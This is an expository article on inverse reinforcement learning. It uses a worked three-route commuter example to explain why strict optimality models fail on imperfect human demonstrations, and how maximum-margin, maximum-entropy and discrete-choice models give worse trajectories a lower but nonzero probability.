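# Why models of near-optimal human behaviour give some probability to worse trajectories, and how inverse reinforcement learning uses this

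## Inferring goals from imperfect behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a rule that scores outcomes, and a program learns by trial and error to behave in a way that scores well. In IRL, the observer has the behaviour and looks for the scoring rule. The agent is usually a person, such as a driver or a pilot, and people make mistakes. They miss turnings, misjudge the traffic and take the second-best road out of habit. An observer who treats every such act as a sign of what the person wanted will conclude that the person had strange goals.

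Drivers often depart from the obvious goal of taking the fastest route. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a study of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, cite an earlier finding that only 35% of 2,517 routes driven by 102 people were the fastest according to a popular commercial route planner. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, had far more data and found similarly that, in nine metropolitan areas, the route with the shortest predicted time exactly matched the route people drove on about 40% of car trips. The best reward they learned from past trips raised the figure to about 50%.

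The other half were not all mistakes. When Ziebart and colleagues showed 21 students a map of a familiar journey with seven possible routes, no route got more than 8 votes under any of six conditions, such as rush hour or fresh snow, and only 6 students chose the same route under all six. People have different preferences, and the same person wants different things on different days. In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues add that a person may know something the observer does not, or may choose partly at random. For example, an observer may be unable to tell a driver who has heard about an accident ahead from one who has missed the exit.

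### A driver with three routes

A commuter with three ways to work is enough to show most of the machinery. Over 100 trips the (invented) record looks like this:

| Route | Minutes | Trips out of 100 | Return if each minute scores −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 70 | −10 |
| B | 11 | 25 | −11 |
| C | 15 | 5 | −15 |

The times never vary, and the driver knows them and cares only about arriving soon. The observer knows the times and the counts but has to infer what the driver cares about.

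A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions from the start of a task to its end. Here the states are places on the road, the actions are turns, and each route is one trajectory. A *demonstration* is a recorded trajectory of someone doing the task, so the observer's 100 demonstrations include only three distinct trajectories. A *reward function* scores states or actions by how much the agent wants them, and the *return* is the total reward along a trajectory. In the robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) also allow for a discount factor that shrinks later rewards before they are summed, but it makes little difference on a ten-minute drive.

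A trajectory is *suboptimal* if its return is lower than the best achievable, so which trajectories are suboptimal depends on the reward function. With a score of −1 per minute, routes B and C are suboptimal. If the driver instead loved the river view on route C enough to give up five minutes for it, the 95 trips on A and B would be suboptimal.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. If the three routes split at a single junction, the driver's policy there gives probabilities of about 0.70 to the turn towards A, 0.25 to the turn towards B and 0.05 to the turn towards C.

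*Feature counts* are totals of measurable properties along a trajectory, such as minutes driven or left turns taken. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described each taxi route by 22 of them, covering the miles on each category of road and the number of turns of each kind. They then assumed that the return is a weighted sum of these counts:

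return(τ) = θ₁f₁(τ) + θ₂f₂(τ) + … + θₖfₖ(τ)

where τ is the trajectory, each f is a feature count and each θ is the weight that the person puts on that feature. Learning the reward function then means learning the weights. The commuter has one feature, minutes, with a weight of −1. Over the 100 trips it averages 0.70 × 10 + 0.25 × 11 + 0.05 × 15 = 10.5 minutes, half a minute more than a driver who never strayed from route A would need.

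The *likelihood* is the probability that a model with a given reward function assigns to the observed demonstrations. If the trips are independent, a model in which the driver has no preference among the three routes, and picks each with probability 1/3, assigns the recorded sequence of 100 trips a probability of (1/3)¹⁰⁰. A model with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 assigns it 0.70⁷⁰ × 0.25²⁵ × 0.05⁵. Both numbers are tiny, as they would be for any exact sequence of 100 trips, but the second is about 2 × 10¹⁵ times the first. Many IRL methods search for the reward function that maximises the likelihood.

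### The problem and its two uses

Arora and Doshi (2018) define the problem formally in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The observer has a set of demonstrations and knows the possible states, the possible actions, and how each action leads from one state to the next. The observer doesn't know the reward function and must find the one that best explains the demonstrations.

Which reward function best explains the trips depends partly on how the observer assumes people turn wants into actions. A reward function alone does not predict behaviour, so the observer needs such an assumption to get from "each minute scores −1" to a forecast of 100 trips. An observer who assumes the driver never errs will forecast 100 trips on A. If the driver sometimes errs, the forecast includes some trips on other routes, and the observer has to decide how rare a one-minute mistake should be and how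 much rarer a five-minute one.

People use inferred goals to predict what a person will do next, perhaps somewhere new, or to act on those goals. The taxi study aimed at prediction, because a navigation device that can forecast a driver's route can warn of an accident on it before the driver has typed in a destination. As an example of the second use, Arora and Doshi describe researchers who learned an expert helicopter operator's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the resulting reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir divide the field a little differently, into cases where someone wants to know the rewards for their own sake and cases where someone wants to learn a policy from an expert.

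Forecasting and assistance require opposite treatment of mistakes. A good forecast of the commuter's behaviour includes the five trips on route C, while a good assistant never suggests that route. When learning the reward, Barnes and colleagues used some models that treated drivers' choices as partly random, but when answering a request for directions, they wanted only the route with the highest return. An assistant can leave out mistakes only if the observer has first separated them from what the person wants, which Barnes and colleagues concede is hard. They expect their system to have learned some rewards that do not reflect travellers' preferences, even after a serious effort to filter out noisy and suboptimal trips.

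### When a road closes

Copying the frequencies would be simpler than inferring rewards. For this commuter on these roads, it would reproduce the behaviour exactly, with 70 trips on A, 25 on B and 5 on C.

Now suppose that the council closes a bridge on route A and the diversion brings the journey to 16 minutes. Anyone copying the old frequencies would still expect 70 trips in 100 on A, which has become the slowest route. A driver who wants to arrive soon will mostly take B, and an observer who has learned that minutes are what matter can work this out without a single new demonstration. The closure changed the minutes and left the driver's wishes alone. (If it had removed route A altogether, the observer could muddle through by rescaling the 25 and the 5. Changed times and newly built roads are the harder cases, because the old counts contain nothing about them.)

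On a real road network, one closure can change the sensible turn at junctions many miles away, because drivers choose turns for where they lead. Ziebart and colleagues point out that a method based on action frequencies therefore has to learn separate frequencies for every destination and combination of conditions, most of them from very few trips. With a reward function, congestion lowers the reward for the affected road and makes the alternatives more probable, while the rewards for all other roads stay the same.

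They compared the reward-based model with rival models using taxi data from 25 cab drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. The rival models predicted each turn from how often drivers had made it before, given either the roads just travelled or the part of the city they were heading for. The best of these frequency models got 86.2% of turns right, against 91.0% for the reward-based model. Adding live traffic reports and the time of day raised the reward-based figure to 93.2%. The gap was wider for whole routes. The frequency model matched at most 62.5% of the distance driven, a planner that always chose the fastest route matched 72.5%, and the reward-based model matched 82.6%. The whole-route comparison somewhat overstates the reward-based model's advantage, because that model had the traffic reports and the frequency model did not. The turn predictions suggest that the extra information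 accounts for only part of the lead.

In the same results, the frequency model became less accurate when it was given the driver's destination more precisely. As Ziebart and colleagues divided the map into finer destination cells, its accuracy on turns fell from 85.8% with one cell to 59.3% with four million, because hardly any past trips ended in any given cell and the model had too little data to count.

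A reward function also takes less memory to store than a policy. Barnes and colleagues, whose road network had 200 million states, note that a table of rewards needs one entry for each state and action, whereas a table of policies needs one for each combination of state, action and destination.

Arora and Doshi make the modest and sound claim that a learned reward transfers better than a policy does, but it is still not reliable after every change. If the council put a toll on route B, we could not infer from the commuter's 100 trips how many minutes a pound is worth to them, because none of those trips involved money.

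### Two senses of "sampling suboptimal trajectories"

The phrase can mean either of two things, and they are easy to run together.

The probability given to worse routes can be a claim about how the driver behaves, and that claim could be wrong. A behaviour model treats the driver's choice each morning as a draw from a probability distribution over routes, in which B and C have some probability even though A is better. In the most common version, a route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its return.

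Worse trajectories can also be included as a step in a computation. To judge whether a reward function fits, an algorithm has to compare the routes the driver took with those the driver could have taken. A city has too many routes to list, and infinitely many if loops are allowed, so some algorithms draw a manageable set of trajectories and make the comparison with those. This set may include routes that no commuter would ever drive. They are included only for the comparison and imply nothing about how often people choose badly.

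Assigning probabilities to worse routes and sampling routes can each occur without the other. An observer of the three-route commuter can assign probabilities to B and C without sampling, because there are few enough routes to list. Large networks can also be handled without sampling. Ziebart and colleagues compared each taxi route with a fixed class of "reasonably good paths" instead of every possible path, both for speed and to limit loops. Barnes and colleagues also rule out listing every route, and use the structure of the road network to compute what they need junction by junction.

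### Origins

Barnes and colleagues trace the problem to Rudolf Kálmán, who posed it in 1964 as inverse optimal control. The machine-learning version dates from *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), in which Ng and Russell tried to extract a reward function from behaviour they assumed was optimal. They found that many reward functions fit any such behaviour, and proposed choosing the one that best separates the observed policy from suboptimal ones. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng put performance ahead of recovering the reward. Their algorithm matches the expert's feature counts. It may never recover the expert's unknown reward function, but it produces a policy that does nearly as well as the expert under that function. If the expert makes mistakes, however, there may be no single optimal policy that matches the counts,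 so the method has to mix several, and many different mixtures will do. In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues replaced the mixture with one probability distribution over all trajectories, in which a higher return means a higher probability. As they later stressed, this model always gives the routes that taxi drivers actually took a probability above zero, which a mixture of optimal policies does not guarantee.

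## Why a model that permits only optimal behaviour fails

Many IRL methods assume that the person being observed always acts optimally. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) still describes this as the typical assumption. It is appealing because the observer needs no theory of mistakes, but it leads to a silly conclusion when applied to the commuter's 100 trips.

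Suppose the return of a route is its travel time in minutes multiplied by some weight, and an observer wants to find the weight that makes a driver's recorded routes most likely. A driver who never errs takes only routes with the highest return, so every other route has probability zero.

| Weight on minutes | Optimal routes | Likelihood of the 100 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Negative (minutes are costly) | A | 1⁷⁰ × 0²⁵ × 0⁵ = 0 |
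| Zero | A, B and C | (1/3)¹⁰⁰, if the driver picks evenly among ties |
| Positive (minutes are pleasant) | C | 0⁷⁰ × 0²⁵ × 1⁵ = 0 |

Any negative weight on time makes the 30 trips on slower routes impossible, whether each minute subtracts one point or a thousand. Only a weight of zero fits the record, so the observer concludes that the driver doesn't care about time, even though 70 of the 100 trips took the fastest road.

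The observer could raise the likelihood by assuming that the driver breaks ties unevenly, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. But those probabilities come from counting trips, not from the reward, so when the bridge closes, the observer can again only copy old frequencies.

A likelihood of zero also doesn't show how badly a reward fits. If the driver had taken A 99 times and B once, a negative weight would still have a likelihood of zero, the same as the theory that the driver enjoys sitting in traffic.

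### One slip is enough

Longer tasks make the problem worse. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of a trajectory as a product over its steps:

p(τ) = p(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × p(s₁|s₀, a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × p(s₂|s₁, a₁) × …

Here p(s₀) is the probability of starting in state s₀, each π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and the remaining terms are the probabilities that each action leads to the next state. If the policy must be optimal, π is zero for any turn that is worse than the best one available, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. The likelihood of a data set is the product of the likelihoods of its trips, so one bad turn in one trip rules out a reward that fits everything else.

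A driver who picks the best turn 99% of the time has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of making no mistakes on a journey with 100 junctions. The chance of making no mistakes on 100 such journeys in a row is about 2 in 10⁴⁴. Given data from those 100 journeys, a model that permits only optimal behaviour will almost certainly reject the driver's true reward, even though the driver is very good.

An observer can sometimes find a different reward that makes a driver's odd turn optimal, perhaps one that favours a particular street. This doesn't work for loops. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) note in *Maximum Margin Planning* that ordinary route planning needs every step to have a negative reward, since otherwise a path might collect unlimited reward. Under any such reward, a trip that circles a block and returns to the same junction is worse than the same trip without the circle, so no choice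 of weights can make the longer trip optimal.

### Rewards that explain nothing

A reward is *degenerate* if it makes every policy optimal. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's test of whether a reward fits an observed policy. In each state, taking the observed action and then following the observed policy must give at least as much expected return as taking any other action first. A reward of zero everywhere always passes, because every expected return is then zero.

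A constant reward also passes if all trajectories are equally long or the task never ends. Kim and colleagues give it as their example of a solution that a solver may return unless something rules it out. For the commuter, the reward has to be constant per trip. Ten points for arriving would make all three routes equally good, whereas a constant penalty per minute would make A the best.

When the behaviour really is optimal, degenerate rewards are a nuisance among many candidates, and Ng and Russell's rule for choosing among rewards removes them. Imperfect behaviour causes the opposite trouble, because there may be no useful candidates left to choose from. Komanduru and Honorio describe a class of problems in which no nonzero reward makes the observed policy optimal. (Strictly, a nonzero constant always does in their setting, where tasks run for ever, so it is better to think of these as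 problems in which only constants survive.)

Adding features can bring the likelihood above zero, but the observer then interprets every mistake as a preference. Suppose that route B has one traffic light fewer than A and route C has the river view. If avoiding the light is worth exactly one minute and the view exactly five, all three routes tie and the 100 trips become possible. The tie is also fragile. If roadworks added ten seconds to A, the model would predict that the driver will never use A again. Komanduru and Honorio find a similar fragility in problems where the observed policy can tie with an alternative but never beat it. The slightest error in estimating where actions lead can then move the problem into a different class, and they conclude that a guaranteed solution would take infinitely many samples.

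### Discarding the imperfect trips

The simplest fix is to discard the trips that don't fit the model. Without the 30 trips on B and C, the commuter's record is 70 trips on A, which have a likelihood of 1 under every negative weight on minutes.

But the observer can't tell which trips were imperfect without already knowing the reward they are trying to find. Someone who suspects that the driver loves the river would keep the five trips on C, discard the other 95, and end up with the theory they began with.

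Discarding every trip that contains a slip also wastes data when journeys are long. With a 1% chance of a slip at each of 100 junctions, the observer must discard about 63 trips in every 100. With a 5% chance, the observer keeps fewer than one in 100. Short trips are less likely to contain a slip, so the remaining data over-represent them.

Milder filtering is common. Ziebart and colleagues cut their taxi recordings into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% of them for being too short, too cyclic or too noisy. These tests did not require knowing what the drivers wanted, and because the model allows for mistakes, the remaining trips did not have to be optimal.

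### Matching averages with a mixture of policies

Abbeel and Ng keep all the data. They assume the expert is trying to maximise a weighted sum of known features, "without necessarily succeeding". Matching the expert's feature counts works because two policies with the same average counts have the same average return, whatever the weights are.

Each policy that their algorithm adds is strictly optimal for some reward. On the commuter's problem, with minutes as the only feature, it would run as follows:

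1. Start from an arbitrary policy, say always taking B, which averages 11 minutes.
2. Find the weight under which the driver's average of 10.5 minutes beats the policies found so far by the widest margin. The driver is quicker than B, so the weight is negative.
3. Compute the optimal policy for that weight, which is always to take A, and add it to the collection.
4. Go back to step 2. The policies now average 10 and 11 minutes, one on each side of 10.5, so no weight makes the driver look better than both, and the algorithm stops.

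The learner then mixes the two policies by tossing a coin before each trip and following the chosen policy until the end. With half the trips on A and half on B, the average is 10.5 minutes, as required.

If the algorithm starts from C instead, it again adds A, but it reaches a different answer because it now has to mix routes of 10 and 15 minutes. It needs A for 90% of trips and C for 10%. Starting from A leads to the same mixture, although the algorithm's first estimate is that the driver prefers longer trips, because the driver's average time is longer than A's.

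| Source of the mixture | A | B | C | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm started from B | 50% | 50% | 0% | 10.5 |
| Algorithm started from A or C | 90% | 0% | 10% | 10.5 |
| The driver's record | 70% | 25% | 5% | 10.5 |

All three rows match the feature count exactly, and the method gives no reason to prefer one over another. Both computed mixtures give probability zero to a route that the driver took, so they fail to forecast the 100 trips, just as the strict model did.

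Mixtures of policies work much better as a way of performing the task, and Abbeel and Ng prove that their algorithm finds a good enough mixture in a limited number of rounds. In a driving simulator, one of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. The learned policies appeared to reproduce every style. The reward weights also looked sensible, with a negative weight on collisions for the careful driver and a positive one for the reckless driver, although the theory doesn't guarantee anything about the weights.

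An assistant that matches the expert also matches the expert's losses, so the commuter's mixtures waste the same half-minute per trip as the commuter. Abbeel and Ng also suggest letting a person inspect the policies in the collection and choose one, since at least one will do about as well as the expert or better. Here that person would choose A, but only because they already know that drivers prefer to arrive early.

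### Maximum margin planning

Ratliff and colleagues wanted to teach mobile robots which ground to cross. A robot's planner uses a map of costs to find the path with the lowest total, and engineers had mostly set those costs by hand. In maximum margin planning, a person draws a good path and the algorithm looks for costs that make the planner choose a similar one.

The demonstrated path's return must exceed that of every alternative by a margin that grows with the alternative's *loss*. The loss measures how far the alternative departs from the demonstration, for example by counting the places it visits that the teacher avoided. An all-zero reward gives every path the same return, so it fails this requirement whenever some alternative has a positive loss.

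Imperfect demonstrations can make the requirement impossible to meet, so the method adds *slack*, which lets a demonstration fall short at a price. For each demonstration, the shortfall is

max over paths y of [return(y) + loss(y)] − return(demonstrated path)

and the algorithm chooses the weights that minimise the average shortfall plus a penalty on large weights. (In one version, it squares the shortfalls first.)

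The commuter's case is small enough to work by hand. Let each minute cost c points, let the loss be 1 for any route other than the one driven, and ignore the penalty on large weights. For c between 0 and 1, the shortfall is 1 − c for a trip on A, 1 + c for a trip on B and 1 + 5c for a trip on C. The average over the record is

0.70(1 − c) + 0.25(1 + c) + 0.05(1 + 5c) = 1 − 0.2c

which falls as c rises. Above c = 1, the trips on A have no shortfall left to remove and the average starts to climb, so the best cost is one point per minute. The method has correctly learned that the driver dislikes delay, from the same 100 trips that forced the strict model to a weight of zero. (The exact figure means little, because doubling the loss would double it.)

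A small change in the counts can undo this success. If the driver had taken A 65 times, B 25 times and C 10 times, the average shortfall would be 1 + 0.1c, which is lowest at c = 0. Five more trips along the river would therefore bring back the degenerate reward, even though nearly two-thirds of trips still took the fastest route. Squaring the shortfalls gives c = 0 for these counts too.

Ziebart and colleagues write that the method has significant drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. They think this happens quite often, either because the person behaves imperfectly or because the planner's map omits something that matters to the person.

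They also point out that the method cannot compute the probability of a path. Even when it learns the right cost for the commuter, it predicts only route A, every morning. It cannot be used to work out whether the commuter is more likely to take B than C on a day they don't take A, or how unlikely each is. The navigation device that warns of accidents ahead needs those probabilities. In a later test on taxi routes, the margin method also predicted less accurately than Ziebart and colleagues' probabilistic model.

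The method's main advantage is that it needs no account of how errors arise. Ratliff and colleagues call it "agnostic" about whether a real reward function lies behind the demonstrations. For example, someone who draws a path on a map for a robot may not be maximising anything. They think feature matching, by contrast, suits cases where the observer believes the agent is acting nearly optimally. In their experiments, one example path over satellite imagery was enough to teach the planner to follow roads in a region it had not seen, and a different example taught it to choose routes hidden among the trees.

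The method also takes little computation, because each update needs only the best path under the current costs, which fast planners already find, and not a sum over all possible paths. The slack does involve some judgement about errors, since in the commuter's case a trip on C lowers the cost of a minute five times as much as a trip on B. But the observer doesn't have to say how often people make five-minute mistakes. Kim and colleagues also avoid such claims, by setting a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best return.

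## A model in which worse trajectories are less probable but possible

The *exponential trajectory model* gives every trajectory some probability, in proportion to the exponential of its return. When each action has only one possible result, the formula is

P(τ) = exp(βR(τ)) / Z

R(τ) is the return of trajectory τ. The *rationality parameter* β is positive, and mistakes become rarer as it increases. Its inverse is the *temperature*. The *normalising constant* Z is the sum of exp(βR) over every trajectory the person could take, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula needs a correction if chance also affects where an action leads.

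With a reward of −1 per minute and β = 1, the commuter's routes come out like this:

| Route | Return | exp(return) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | 0.0000454 | 72.7% |
| B | −11 | 0.0000167 | 26.8% |
| C | −15 | 0.0000003 | 0.5% |

The driver took A 70 times and B 25 times in 100 trips, so the model's predictions for both are close without any fitting. Its prediction for C is poor, because it gives C a probability of 1 in 200 and the driver took it five times. But the record now has a likelihood above zero, whereas the strict model gave it zero under any dislike of delay. The likelihood is about 1.5 × 10¹² times what it would be if the driver had no preference.

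Dividing one route's probability by another's removes Z:

P(A) / P(B) = exp(β × (R(A) − R(B))) = e ≈ 2.7

Only differences in return affect the forecast, so roadworks that add ten minutes to all three routes leave it unchanged. Levine (2018) points out in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* that the temperature can always be absorbed by rescaling the reward. For example, a reward of −2 per minute with β = 0.5 gives the same forecasts as −1 per minute with β = 1.

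Z can be infinite if the road network has loops, because a driver can then repeat a loop any number of times before arriving. Ziebart and colleagues note that this can happen even when every reward is negative. For instance, if the number of possible routes doubles with each extra road and β = 1, each road's reward must be below −0.69 (minus the natural logarithm of 2) for Z to be finite. They add that Z is always finite at the weights that maximise entropy, a principle explained below, as long as all the demonstrated trips reach their destination.

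### Some mistakes matter more than others

Benhamou and Saltiel give the informal case for a model of this kind in *Reframing Control as an Inference Problem*, lecture slides for a Paris course based on Levine's deep reinforcement learning course at Berkeley. They ask what to do if data on human behaviour is not optimal, and answer that "some mistakes matter more than others", that behaviour is partly random, and that good behaviour is still the most likely.

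In a cruder model of mistakes, the commuter takes the best route 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the others at random. That model predicts 15 trips on B and 15 on C. It makes a one-minute mistake as common as a five-minute one, but the commuter took B five times as often as C.

But the remarks on the slides also fit functions other than the exponential. For example, a route's probability could be proportional to 1/(1 + m)², where m is the number of minutes it loses compared with the best route. The routes' probabilities would then be 78%, 20% and 2%, and everything on the slides would still hold. Deriving the exponential requires further assumptions, and researchers have made quite different ones.

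### Maximum entropy

*Entropy* measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

H(P) = −Σ P(τ) log P(τ)

With natural logarithms, the entropy of a choice among three routes is zero if one is certain and log 3, or about 1.10, if all are equally likely. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, credit Jaynes (1957) with the principle of maximum entropy, under which a forecaster picks the "least committed" distribution that fits the known constraints.

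In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues applied this principle to feature matching. They chose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the average feature counts.

Suppose the forecaster knows only that the commuter averages 10.5 minutes. To maximise entropy under that constraint, we can use Lagrange multipliers, which attach a price to each constraint. Setting the derivative for each route to zero gives

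−log P(τ) − 1 + θf(τ) + λ = 0

where f(τ) is the route's time in minutes, θ is the multiplier for the average and λ is the multiplier that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for P(τ) gives exp(θf(τ)) times a constant, and that constant has to be 1/Z. With several features, θf(τ) becomes the weighted sum of feature counts, which is the return, with β absorbed into the weights.

For the commuter, the average comes to 10.5 minutes when θ is about −0.60:

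| Distribution | A | B | C | Average minutes | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of A and B | 50% | 50% | 0% | 10.5 | 0.69 |
| Mixture of A and C | 90% | 0% | 10% | 10.5 | 0.33 |
| The driver's record | 70% | 25% | 5% | 10.5 | 0.75 |
| Maximum entropy | 62.5% | 34.3% | 3.1% | 10.5 | 0.77 |

The maximum entropy distribution doesn't reproduce the record because it uses only the average.

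This derivation does not explain how the driver decides. The weight θ is a multiplier on a constraint. It is negative if the driver averages less than 12 minutes, which is the average for three equally likely routes, and positive if the driver averages more. Reading θ as what the driver wants requires a further assumption. In their 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues instead recommend treating utilities as "potentials for inferring a probability distribution over decisions".

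The derivation assumes that the observer has listed the right features and knows their averages, and that routes with the same feature counts deserve the same probability. It also fails when an average is at the limit of what the routes allow. If the driver averaged exactly 10 minutes, only A would fit, and no finite θ gives B and C a probability of zero. Ziebart and colleagues avoid such cases by assuming that every choice has a positive probability, and note that matching the averages only approximately would also work.

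### A guarantee against the worst case

The principle of maximum entropy has long been controversial. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) develops a justification for it that treats forecasting as a game, an approach the paper traces back at least to Topsøe in 1979.

The forecaster announces a probability q(τ) for each route τ, then receives a penalty of −log q(τ), called the *log loss*, if the driver takes route τ. The penalty is small if the forecaster gave that route a high probability and infinite if the forecaster gave it zero probability. The forecaster knows that the driver averages 10.5 minutes and wants to minimise the worst-case expected loss, which is the highest expected loss that any driving habits with that average could produce.

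Under the maximum entropy forecast, the loss on a route is log Z − θf(τ). This is linear in minutes, so the expected loss depends only on the average number of minutes. For every driver who averages 10.5 minutes, the expected loss is therefore 0.77, which is the entropy of the forecast. No other forecast can guarantee a lower expected loss, because the driver's true habits might be the maximum entropy distribution, and in that case the forecast with the lowest expected loss is that distribution.

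The table gives the expected log loss of three forecasts. Every set of habits that averages 10.5 minutes lies between the two outer columns.

| Forecast (A, B, C) | True habits 50%, 50%, 0% | True habits 70%, 25%, 5% | True habits 90%, 0%, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Copy of the record (70%, 25%, 5%) | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Half A, half B | 0.69 | Infinite | Infinite |

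Copying the record does slightly better if the driver's habits stay the same, but it can do worse if they change. In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues extended the guarantee to sequences of decisions, where the forecaster predicts each action from what has happened so far.

The guarantee depends on the choice of penalty. Grünwald and Dawid extend the argument to many other penalties, each with its own version of entropy and its own family of safest forecasts, which for log loss is the exponential family. The Brier score, for example, penalises the squared error of the announced probabilities. Under that score, the probabilities in the safest forecast for the commuter fall in a straight line, by about 11 percentage points for each extra minute, giving 54.8% to A, 44.0% to B and 1.2% to C. If the commuter averaged 10.3 minutes, the safest forecast would give 70% to A, 30% to B and nothing to C.

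Log loss would never lead to a zero probability there, because a single trip on C would then produce an infinite loss. The guarantee therefore gives bad routes a positive probability because of how it penalises surprises, whatever drivers are like. Grünwald and Dawid take no side on whether people should use the principle. They warn that worst-case reasoning has its own problems, and that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence.

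### Conditioning on success

Levine derives the exponential by treating planning as inference. He attaches an imaginary yes-or-no variable, called optimality, to each step of a task. The variable is "yes" with probability exp(r), where r is the reward for that step. He then works out how probable each trajectory is, given that the variable is "yes" at every step.

Suppose the commuter picks one of the three routes at random and has to pass a test in every minute of the drive. With a reward of −1 per minute, the chance of passing each test is e⁻¹, or about 37%. A driver on route A passes all ten tests about once in 22,000 trips. A driver passes every test about once in 60,000 trips on route B and once in 3.3 million on route C. Among the trips that pass every test, 72.7% are on A, 26.8% on B and 0.5% on C. The chances multiply from one minute to the next, and a product of exponentials is the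 exponential of the sum, so the chance of passing every test on a route is the exponential of its return.

Levine concedes that exp(r) may at first seem "a peculiar and arbitrary choice", but defends it by the natural distribution that follows from it. A stronger defence is that, if the tests are independent, exponentials are the only smooth functions that make the chance of passing all of them depend only on the total return. If the chance of passing a step were instead 1/(1 + cost), with cost in minutes, a driver would pass a single four-minute step 20% of the time but four one-minute steps only 6% of the time, although the total cost is the same.

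The construction needs rewards that are never positive, because exp(r) would otherwise exceed one and could not be a probability. Levine suggests either subtracting the highest possible reward from every step or dropping the variables and using exp(r) as a weight that need not be a probability. The subtraction doesn't change the relative probabilities of trajectories in his setting, where they all have the same number of steps. If trajectories differ in length, it penalizes the longer ones.

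Levine also assumes that, before conditioning, the person is equally likely to take any action. He notes that this loses no generality, because the reward can include any other starting tendency. This is convenient mathematically but awkward for IRL, because a commuter who turns towards B out of habit has the same reward function as one who likes B.

### How much the average trip loses

Levine shows that, when actions have certain results, the exponential distribution maximises the expected return plus the entropy. From this we can work out how far the model's average trip falls short of the best one. For any distribution Q over the trajectories,

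E_Q[R] + H(Q)/β = (log Z)/β − KL(Q‖P)/β

where E_Q[R] is the expected return under Q, P is the exponential model and KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(τ) log(Q(τ)/P(τ)). This last quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from P. It is never negative, and it is zero only when Q and P are the same, so no distribution has a higher total on the left-hand side than P does.

One possible Q puts all its probability on the best trajectory. Its entropy is zero, so its total is just the best return, R_max. The exponential model must do at least as well:

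E_P[R] + H(P)/β ≥ R_max

The entropy of a choice among N trajectories is at most log N. Rearranging gives

R_max − E_P[R] ≤ H(P)/β ≤ (log N)/β

For the commuter, N is 3 and log N is about 1.10. The table compares the bound with the actual loss for several values of β, with the reward at −1 per minute:

| β | A | B | C | Average minutes lost | Bound in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.00 | None |
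| 0.1 | 39.8% | 36.0% | 24.2% | 1.57 | 10.99 |
| 0.5 | 59.2% | 35.9% | 4.9% | 0.60 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 72.7% | 26.8% | 0.5% | 0.29 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 4.7% | Under 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Infinity | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

As β approaches zero, every exponential approaches one and all routes become equally likely, however bad they are. As β grows without limit, the probability of the best route approaches one, or is shared equally among the best routes if there is a tie. The model that permits only optimal behaviour is therefore a limiting case of this one, and at any finite β a trip on C is still possible.

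The bound gives "near-optimal" a definite meaning, because the observer's choice of β limits the average loss. It is rather loose for three routes, since at β = 0.1 it allows a loss of 11 minutes, while the worst route loses only five. It also weakens as tasks get longer. A journey with 20 junctions and two choices at each has about a million possible routes, which raises the bound to 13.9/β, and each further junction adds another 0.69/β. How close the average loss comes to the bound depends on how many of the routes are mediocre.

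### Reasons the observer cannot see

Economists had the same problem with models of strictly optimal behaviour, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. McFadden addressed it for single choices in 1973, and Rust extended the approach to sequences of decisions in 1987. In their models, people always choose what is best for them, but the observer can't see everything that affects which choice is best.

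Suppose that each morning the value of a route τ is R(τ) + ε(τ), where ε(τ) is a *shock* that the driver knows about and the observer does not, such as an errand or a craving for a particular bakery. The driver takes the route with the highest total. The shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x/σ)), where σ sets the size of the shocks. Adding the same constant to every shock does not change which route the driver takes.

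To find how often each route wins, write w for exp(−u/σ), where u is any possible value. The probability that route i has a total below u is then exp(−w × exp(Rᵢ/σ)). The probability that all the routes are below u is the product of such terms, exp(−wS), where S is the sum of exp(R/σ) over all routes. Route i wins if its total is u and all the others are lower. Adding this up over every possible u gives

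P(i) = ∫ exp(Rᵢ/σ) × exp(−wS) dw = exp(Rᵢ/σ) / S

with w running from zero to infinity. This is the exponential trajectory model again, with β = 1/σ and Z = S. For the commuter with β = 1, the shocks have a standard deviation of about 1.3 minutes.

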